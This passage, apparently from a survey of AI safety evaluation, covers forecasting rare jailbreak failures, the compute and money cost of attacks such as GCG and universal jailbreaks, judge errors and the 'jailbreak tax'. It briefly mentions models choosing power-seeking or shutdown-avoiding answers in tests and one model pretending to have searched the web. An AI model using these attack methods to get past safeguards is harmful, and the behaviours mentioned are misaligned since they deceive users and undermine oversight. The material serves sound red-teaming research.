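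The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate of 86%, which Jones and colleagues repeat in a summary for general readers. The 86% covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, while the 72% also includes harder cases, such as forecasts from 100 queries to 90,000.

The method's forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the alternative. Its advantage was smaller for aggregate risk, where the errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude.

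A model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 where harmful answers were very rare, and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The error was 0.47, a factor of about 3, when they assumed that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test.

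In some cases, the worst query's elicitation probability exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the test. The method predicted this in 75% of these cases, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms. The method also needs ten test queries with measurable elicitation probabilities, so the tester cannot extrapolate if every sampled answer is safe.

### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming budgets

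Rare failures can also come from uses that look harmless. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They gave the model 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer under any system prompt.

The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal fit. Their advantage was much smaller, 14 points against 18, when no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers combined answers across sets of ten questions, the log-normal fit did slightly better, with an error of 6 points against 7. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act.

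The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The goal was to find the query with the highest elicitation probability. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

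### When the test set misses something

The forecast depends on two assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, set out clearly. The line must stay straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of queries that will have the highest scores. Drawing the test at random from the right distribution doesn't guarantee the second. If a kind of query makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, the chance that it is absent from $m$ test queries but present among $n$ deployment queries is

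$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big]$$

If one kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will include none of that kind while a deployment of 90,000 will include at least one. The ten highest test scores then all come from other kinds of query, and extending a line through them to predict the highest score in deployment may give a figure that is far too low.

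Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

By contrast, only 34% of worst-query forecasts were too low in the original experiments. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain the earlier result. Omitting a kind of query from the test pushes the forecast down, and real prompts probably vary more than queries generated from one instruction per topic. The size of the test can also change the direction of the error. On a broader set of flagged WildChat prompts, the average forecast for one small model was too low with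 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model to make its failures easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 with little change to the model's other behaviour. They warn that such training could lower a model's risk scores without making it safer.

An attacker who optimises prompts no longer draws them from the distribution, so no value of $n$ represents the attacker's effort. Even a few optimised prompts can make a forecast inaccurate. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must protect a password, and made 0.32% of the prompts optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, and the forecasts tended to be too low.

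Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they left changes in the distribution to later work. Their forecasts therefore estimate how much risk grows with scale but don't put an upper limit on what a worst-case search could find. Such a search may also find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Another approach is to estimate how often a model produces one particular output. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used language models with one, two or four layers and precisely defined distributions of random inputs. For each distribution, they chose tokens that the model outputs between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation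 method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Random sampling on that budget nearly always gives an estimate of zero. Importance sampling instead draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that produces the output more often than the original distribution $p$, and corrects for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the chosen token. If $q$ makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts for a thousandth as much. A tester who can calculate these weights can therefore use a search for failures to estimate their average rate.

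Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extends it to unseen outputs. Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling fails if the search finds no examples. For example, Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

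In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up on similarly small models, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero. The best method depended on how bad each kind of error was. A method that tends to overestimate did well when missing a risk was much worse than raising a false alarm.

Researchers have since applied importance sampling to larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a version of the model altered to behave less safely, which reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a query's elicitation probability by a factor of 10 to 20. This method could replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues relied on, but the tester needs the model's weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues,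 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

The tail-risk paper also found that ordinary rewording could change a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. The researchers used 30% of their reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were good. However, they split 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries at random, so most of the queries in the 70% were new wordings of requests already in the 30%, which are much easier to forecast than new kinds of request.

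### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often it misbehaved and later ran the same count on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the prediction system after the model's release.

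An average-case evaluation with realistic prompts was better than a set of difficult prompts at predicting whether rates of misbehaviour would rise or fall. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and the researchers could compare the two sets, the realistic prompts predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the realistic prompts predicted the direction correctly for about 84% of changes of at least that size.

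Over three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed most.

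The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

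Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures on kinds of prompts that those conversations don't contain. It can also miss very rare failures, as any random sample can, such as one that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

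## What an attack costs in computation

The number of attempts doesn't measure how much computation an attack uses, because some attempts take far more than others. A simple template attack inserts the request into ready-made text and runs the model once, while a single step of a gradient attack such as GCG may test more than a hundred versions of the text. Two attacks can therefore have the same success rate after ten steps but use very different amounts of computation.

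Security researchers call this effort the work factor, and they compare it with the attacker's resources. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible four-letter passwords, which may be enough to stop someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. This calculation holds only if the attacker has no faster method than trying every password. With language models, there may always be a more efficient attack that nobody has found, so the computation measured for a known attack is only an upper limit on what the most efficient attack would need.

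### Counting the operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the work factor of jailbreaks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens uses about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient adds about twice that amount.

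They compared three attacks. In each step of all three, the target model writes an answer and a judge with 8 billion parameters decides whether it is harmful. The template attack picks at random from eight ready-made ways of presenting a request. Iterative rewriting also runs a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, which reads the last answer and rewrites the prompt. GCG computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate changes to the text, which the researchers count as 131 runs of the target. One step of GCG then costs

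$$c_{\text{GCG}} = 131 \cdot 2N L_{\text{text}} + 2N L_{\text{answer}} + 2N_{\text{judge}} L_{\text{judge}}$$

The paper's average lengths are about four times too large to fit its own results, perhaps because they are measured in characters instead of tokens. The table uses a quarter of those lengths to estimate the computation for one step, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

| Part of the step | Target with 0.5 billion parameters | Target with 7 billion parameters |
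|---|---|---|
| Target's answer | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Judge's verdict | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient search | 3.3 | 45.9 |
| Template attack, total | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Gradient attack, total | 11.3 | 54.7 |

On the larger target, a gradient step takes about six times as much computation as a template step. Without the judge, it would take more than 50 times as much.

### Risk as a function of computation

For each limit of $\lambda$ steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, $R(\lambda)$, and the average computation used per request, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$. The attack on a request stops once it succeeds, so easy requests use less computation. They call the plot of $R$ against $\bar{C}$ a risk-compute curve.

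They summarise each curve with two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average spending per request at the first limit where the attack has broken half of the requests:

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_\lambda \{\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}$$

If the attack never breaks half, the value is infinite. Average efficiency describes the whole curve:

$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar{C}_{\max}} \int R \, d\bar{C}$$

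As written, this is the average height of the curve, which has no units. The paper reports it as risk per TFLOP, so the published values apparently include another division by computation. They can still be used to compare attacks that never reach 50% risk, whereas the computation needed to reach 50% can't. For example, neither iterative rewriting nor the gradient attack succeeded on half of the requests against one version of the model Tulu 3, but rewriting was seven times as efficient.

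The experiments covered ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, and the researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. They used 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar collection. The figures below are for HarmBench unless stated otherwise. Results on JailbreakBench were very similar, partly because the two collections share some requests.

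### Later training can make a model easier to break

Tulu 3 is useful for studying training because its developers released the model after each stage. They fine-tuned a base model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs.

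| Tulu 3 after | Gradient attack | Iterative rewriting | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 100%, 59.3 | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 9.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31%, not reached | 42%, not reached | 50%, 52.4 |
| Preference training | 52%, 521.2 | 75%, 79.9 | 67%, 40.9 |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 54%, 503.6 | 79%, 72.4 | 90%, 25.7 |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and all three attacks worked better after the later training stages. Developers normally release the final version, which was not the most robust one here. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training fitted a fixed set of examples too closely and that rewarding checkable answers weakened refusals. They didn't test either explanation, and they studied only one family of models, so their results don't establish how common the pattern is.

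For the base model, all three success rates are 100%, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The gradient attack, however, needed 6.4 times as much compute as the template attack to reach 50% risk.

### What a larger model adds to the cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. The compute the gradient attack needed to reach 50% risk rose about 20-fold between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. For the template attack, it rose 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. They conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

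This contrast depends heavily on which computation is counted. By the estimates above, a gradient step takes nearly five times as much computation on the larger model because the model itself takes more to run. The gradient attack also needed about four times as many steps, and only the extra steps show greater resistance. For the template attack, the computation per step hardly changed because the judge accounts for nearly all of it, while the number of steps rose about 2.5-fold. Without the judge, total computation would have risen roughly 60-fold for the gradient attack and 35-fold for the template attack. An attacker has to check the answers somehow, but might do it by reading them.

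The success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack, but only from 99% to 94% for the template attack.

Even a 20-fold increase in computation may not deter anyone, because the gradient attack took at most about 10 hours on a single GPU for all 200 requests, or three minutes per request.

An attacker may also save computation by searching on a small model and using the result on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised text against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried it on Qwen3-8B, where it succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success soon levelled off, so more searching on the small model would probably have added little. They didn't run the gradient attack directly on Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell how much success the attacker gives up by searching on the small model instead.

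Other evidence suggests that size alone gives unreliable protection. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were often more robust, but not consistently. On the spam task, one model was more than 50 times the size of another and still easier to attack. Among chat models with safety training, the larger ones did resist harmful requests better.

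Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used for attack and defence. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its previous amount to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think it might eventually reverse, though that is an extrapolation from fairly small models.

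### A safety change with opposite results

How well a safety intervention appears to work can depend on which attack the tester chooses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes extra safety training that turned Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-4B-SafeRL by rewarding helpful answers and penalising both harmful answers and refusals. On a fixed set of 2,000 harmful prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 98.1% according to one judge, and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to another. The training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably contributed to the increase.

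Ehghaghi and colleagues then attacked both versions.

| Attack | Success rate before safety training | Success rate after | Compute to 50% risk before (TFLOPs) | Compute to 50% risk after (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template attack | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Iterative rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient attack | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

A tester who used only iterative rewriting would conclude that the safety training had worked fairly well, while one who used only the gradient attack would conclude that it had made the model much less safe. The two attacks also gave opposite results on JailbreakBench, where the success rate fell from 96% to 74% with rewriting and rose from 28% to 63% with the gradient attack.

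Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used prompts in natural language, while GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in those prompts. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to attack. One possible reason is that the training penalised refusals. On the fixed prompts, the refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%, as the model learned to give safe answers instead of refusing. A model that seldom refuses may be easier for GCG to push towards a compliant opening, though neither paper tests this.

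The results for iterative rewriting also changed with the attacker's compute budget. The original model was more robust at small budgets, and the safety-trained version did better only as the budget grew. Compute to 50% risk also varied with the kind of harm. For the safety-trained model under the template attack, it was about five times as high for harassment as for cybercrime, so an average over all requests is a poor guide to the compute needed for one kind of misuse.

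Some of the successes may not be real. The judge read the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so an attack could drift towards a harmless question and still count as a success. At least one success printed in the paper looks like this.

Ten steps is also a small search. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 rounds, and the evolutionary search in the retest of twelve defences was even longer. "Not reached" therefore means only that ten steps weren't enough. With more steps, the gradient attack might break most requests on both versions of Qwen3-4B, in which case the safety training would have changed only how quickly the attack succeeds.

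Anyone can download these models' weights, so a gradient attack on them is realistic. But someone with the weights may be able to use attacks that take less computation, such as removing the direction that carries refusal, which needs no separate search for each request. The experiments didn't include such attacks.

### The attacker's own ability

When a language model writes the attacks, their success depends on how capable that model is. In 2025, researchers tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with the attacker's scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Understanding people may help a model find persuasive prompts, although the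 correlation doesn't prove this.

The Gemini 4 Argon results fit this pattern, since weaker Gemini models failed against Argon where Argon itself sometimes succeeded. A developer who uses the same attacking model on each new release could therefore see the success rate fall even if the safeguards are no better. Counting operations doesn't correct for this, because two models of the same size need about the same computation to run but may differ greatly in ability. The rewriting model that Ehghaghi and colleagues used had 7 billion parameters, which made it a reasonable match for targets of up to 8 billion. It would be far weaker than a leading commercial model, so the amounts of computation they measured can't simply be scaled up to larger targets.

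### What computation leaves out

Researchers disagree about which attacks use computation most efficiently. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types and found that using language models to rewrite prompts tended to be more efficient than optimising tokens. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) found that optimisation did better, even when a filter rejected unnatural text.

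The way researchers count human work may explain part of this disagreement. The strongest attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested searches for text to add to a human-written template. It succeeded on 82% of requests on average, against 24% for GCG, which has no such template, and 13% for iterative rewriting. The measured computation includes the search but not the skilled work of writing the template.

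When the target model runs on a company's servers, it may be better to count an attack's calls to the model than its computation. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that calls are the scarce resource, because companies limit how many a user can make and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. An outsider can also count calls exactly, but usually can't calculate how many operations a commercial model performs without knowing its size.

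In a comparison of eleven attacks with up to 100 calls per request, the ranking changed with the number of calls allowed. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a tree search guided by a language model broke 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. Within 100 calls, best-of-N broke 96.0% and the tree search 91.5%. A set of eight ready-made templates broke an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, more than all but one of the automated attacks achieved with 100 calls.

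The one exception, an attack called ReNeLLM, broke 98.7% and needed an average of 3.9 calls to the target. It needs so few because it rewrites and checks each prompt before sending it, which takes many calls to the attacker's own model. This suits an attacker who is worried about being caught but has plenty of computing power. None of the attacks driven by a language model used the fewest calls of both kinds.

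A single total would hide this trade-off. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) instead records separate figures for each attack's model runs, time and operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues defend the single total, arguing that operations can be converted into energy, time or money for given hardware. That works for an attacker who runs every model involved, but someone attacking a commercial model pays by the token. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses token prices to estimate costs in dollars.

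## What a universal jailbreak costs in money and expert time

Someone who wants help with a whole project, such as making a weapon, needs answers to many harmful requests. Finding a new jailbreak for each one is slow, so a universal jailbreak, a single reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, is much more useful. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated how much it costs to find one. In July 2026 it tested four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

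### Random attacks and expert attacks

FAR.AI assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice but not tailoring the attacks to any particular model. All 1,500 attacks were static, although some included a follow-up message written in advance.

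The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Trying every attack on every request and model would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

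1. Each attack faced 8 requests from the domain and went on to the next stage if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. The remaining attacks faced 24 different requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

The first stage saves a lot of money and rarely discards a good attack. For example, an attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 out of 8.

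The judge was GPT-5.4-mini. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details that FAR.AI had listed in advance.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
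| Average spending per jailbreak found by random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

These counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks qualified, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were therefore 12 times as likely to qualify on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. These figures come from one red-teamer, so another expert might do better or worse.

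Random search was still good at showing where a model was weak. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could use cheap random attacks to find the weakest domains, but the success rates of those attacks would greatly understate how often a skilled attacker's attempts succeed there.

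A newer model isn't always harder to break. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but found a similar or greater number on Grok 4.5 in the other four domains.

The number of universal jailbreaks is not an attack success rate. A model could fail on all 72 requests in a domain and have no universal jailbreak, if a different attack worked on each request.

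### The gap, and what the filters add

To measure failures without a jailbreak, FAR.AI sent each request ten times in plain words and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. Grok failed on 15 of 360 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Although Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same average-case result, random search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

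The table shows results by domain for the two weaker models. "Blocked" is the share of plain requests that the company's software stopped before the model wrote anything. The price is FAR.AI's estimate of what one universal jailbreak in that domain would cost an attacker.

| Domain | Grok: blocked | Grok: plain requests answered | Grok: price | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: plain requests answered | Gemini: price |
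|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 0 of 72 | $102 | 1% | 0 of 72 | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | 1 of 72 | over $14,200 | 99% | 0 of 72 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 7 of 72 | $136 | 0% | 0 of 72 | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | 4 of 72 | $164 | 0% | 1 of 72 | $316 |
| Hacking | 0% | 3 of 72 | $206 | 0% | 0 of 72 | $581 |

Grok answered none of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the domain where it cost the least to jailbreak. A universal chemical jailbreak succeeds on at least 75% of the same requests, scored by the same judge, so the gap between the plain and jailbroken success rates is at least 75 percentage points. For radiological and nuclear requests, the gap is at least 65 points. Each plain request was tried ten times, so the gap would probably be larger if each were tried only once.

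Biology was the only domain where neither model had a universal jailbreak, and the only one where both companies blocked most plain requests before the model answered. This is some evidence that a separate filter helps. But blocking 39% of plain chemical requests didn't protect Grok much. Anthropic's software blocked every plain request to Fable 5. OpenAI's blocked at most 20% of plain requests about chemicals, explosives or radiological and nuclear material, but GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in those domains, so the model's own refusals or other checks probably provided much of the protection.

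FAR.AI recommends combining safety training, filters, and monitoring of the model's reasoning or internal activations. If three safeguards each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. The combined protection is usually weaker than this because real safeguards aren't independent. An attack that disguises a request from one may also disguise it from another.

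### A price when nothing worked

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This calculation doesn't work when the number is zero, so FAR.AI also used a second method. It imagines an attacker who tries attacks in random order, tests each on 8 requests, gives the promising ones a longer test of about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. The expected price is

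$$\text{price} \approx c \times m \times \frac{n}{W} \times r$$

where $c$ is the average price of an attempt, $m$ the average number of attempts spent on each attack, $n$ the number of attacks in the pool and $W$ the number expected to pass both tests. The factor $r$ raises the price when many of the successful attacks are near copies of one another. This correction seems unnecessary for an attacker who chooses at random, because the chance of success on each draw depends only on the share of attacks that work.

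If no attack works, $W$ is zero and the price is infinite. FAR.AI then sets $W$ to 3, the highest number of successes plausibly consistent with observing none, under the rule of three. With 1,000 attacks, at most about 1 in 333 works, so the attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI puts the lower bound on the price at $14,200.

A failed search usually gives no such limit, but this one drew attacks at random from a defined set of combinations, and the limit applies only to that set. Even if only 0.3% of 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working combinations that an attacker could find.

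FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. This claim is stronger than the method supports, because $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, and some attackers will get lucky and spend less. If 1 attack in 333 works, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 tries.

The $14,200 lower bound is also only a rough guide. Testing attacks on 8 requests first reduces the median price of jailbreaking Grok from $925 to $164, because the attacker wastes less money on attacks that don't work. The test should also reduce the lower bound, according to the formula. But FAR.AI gives the same bound with and without the test, and for every model and domain where no attack worked, even though the models' prices per attempt differ. FAR.AI apparently applied one common figure, and the bound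 for an attacker who tests attacks first could be much lower.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok and more than $14,000 for the strongest models, a difference of over 200-fold, but the two figures come from different methods. If the method behind the $14,000 figure is used throughout, the lower bound for the strongest models is about 70 to 140 times Grok's cost in the four domains where Grok had universal jailbreaks, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report counts an attack as universal if it works in just one domain, and it found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

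These prices cover only payments to use the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building those tools and the red-teamer's time and years of experience.

### What the judge and the search missed

FAR.AI's staff checked the judge against their own labels for 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbroken and missed 23.6% of those that were. If those misses are random, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold.

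In biology, the judge missed 33% of true jailbreaks. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average, so the judge's misses may partly explain the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 still reached the threshold. The 33% estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 answers.

Successful attacks that the judge missed are less likely to explain the results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The staff checked 200 randomly chosen answers to attacks on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reviewed the cases where they disagreed with the judge, and found no true jailbreaks.

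A more serious limit is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each refusal. These can be especially effective against the strongest models, but running one for every request and model would have been too expensive. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The results therefore show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common static attacks, but are weak evidence about how well they would resist adaptive ones.

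Companies have released newer models since July. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. We can't convert these averages into the price of a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether any single attack works reliably.

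### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make it worse at the task. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. If jailbroken answers are often wrong, a $58 universal jailbreak may be much less useful than it seems.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. It is hard to judge the quality of instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse ordinary questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. For the attempts where the model didn't refuse, they defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its original accuracy that it lost:

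$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%.

In one version of the test, researchers reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs and other dangerous things, which triggered the model's own safety training. Because the strange wording might itself have made the problems harder, they also replaced the dangerous things with unicorns and other odd but harmless things, and kept only the problems that the model could still solve.

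The tax varied widely, even among jailbreaks with similar success rates. Attacks that used a language model to rewrite the prompt cut math accuracy by up to 92%, while the best jailbreaks caused little or no loss. Attack success rates can therefore greatly overstate how much useful help an attacker gets. But an attacker can choose a jailbreak with a low tax, so the average across jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much protection the tax provides.

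More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the difference arose because 19 of the jailbreaks disguised the text with codes that the weaker models often couldn't decode.

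The tax remains on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested knowledge. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut its performance by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance more on a long project than on a set of separate questions, though the test covered only one task.

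Most of the jailbreaks also involved a trade-off between getting past filters and keeping the model useful. Anthropic protects its leading models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to recognise dangerous conversations. Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against these filters with 25 harmful biology requests. Some complicated codes got past the filters between 52% and 92% of the time, but made the model about a third less accurate. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got through.

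The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, one of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. This black-box attack searches for text to place before a request. It got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Making the attack better at evading the filters didn't increase the tax. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable. That conclusion is reasonable for attackers who can run such a search, but the tax may still limit those who rely on simpler methods.

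The price of a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm it makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

### Cost in human time

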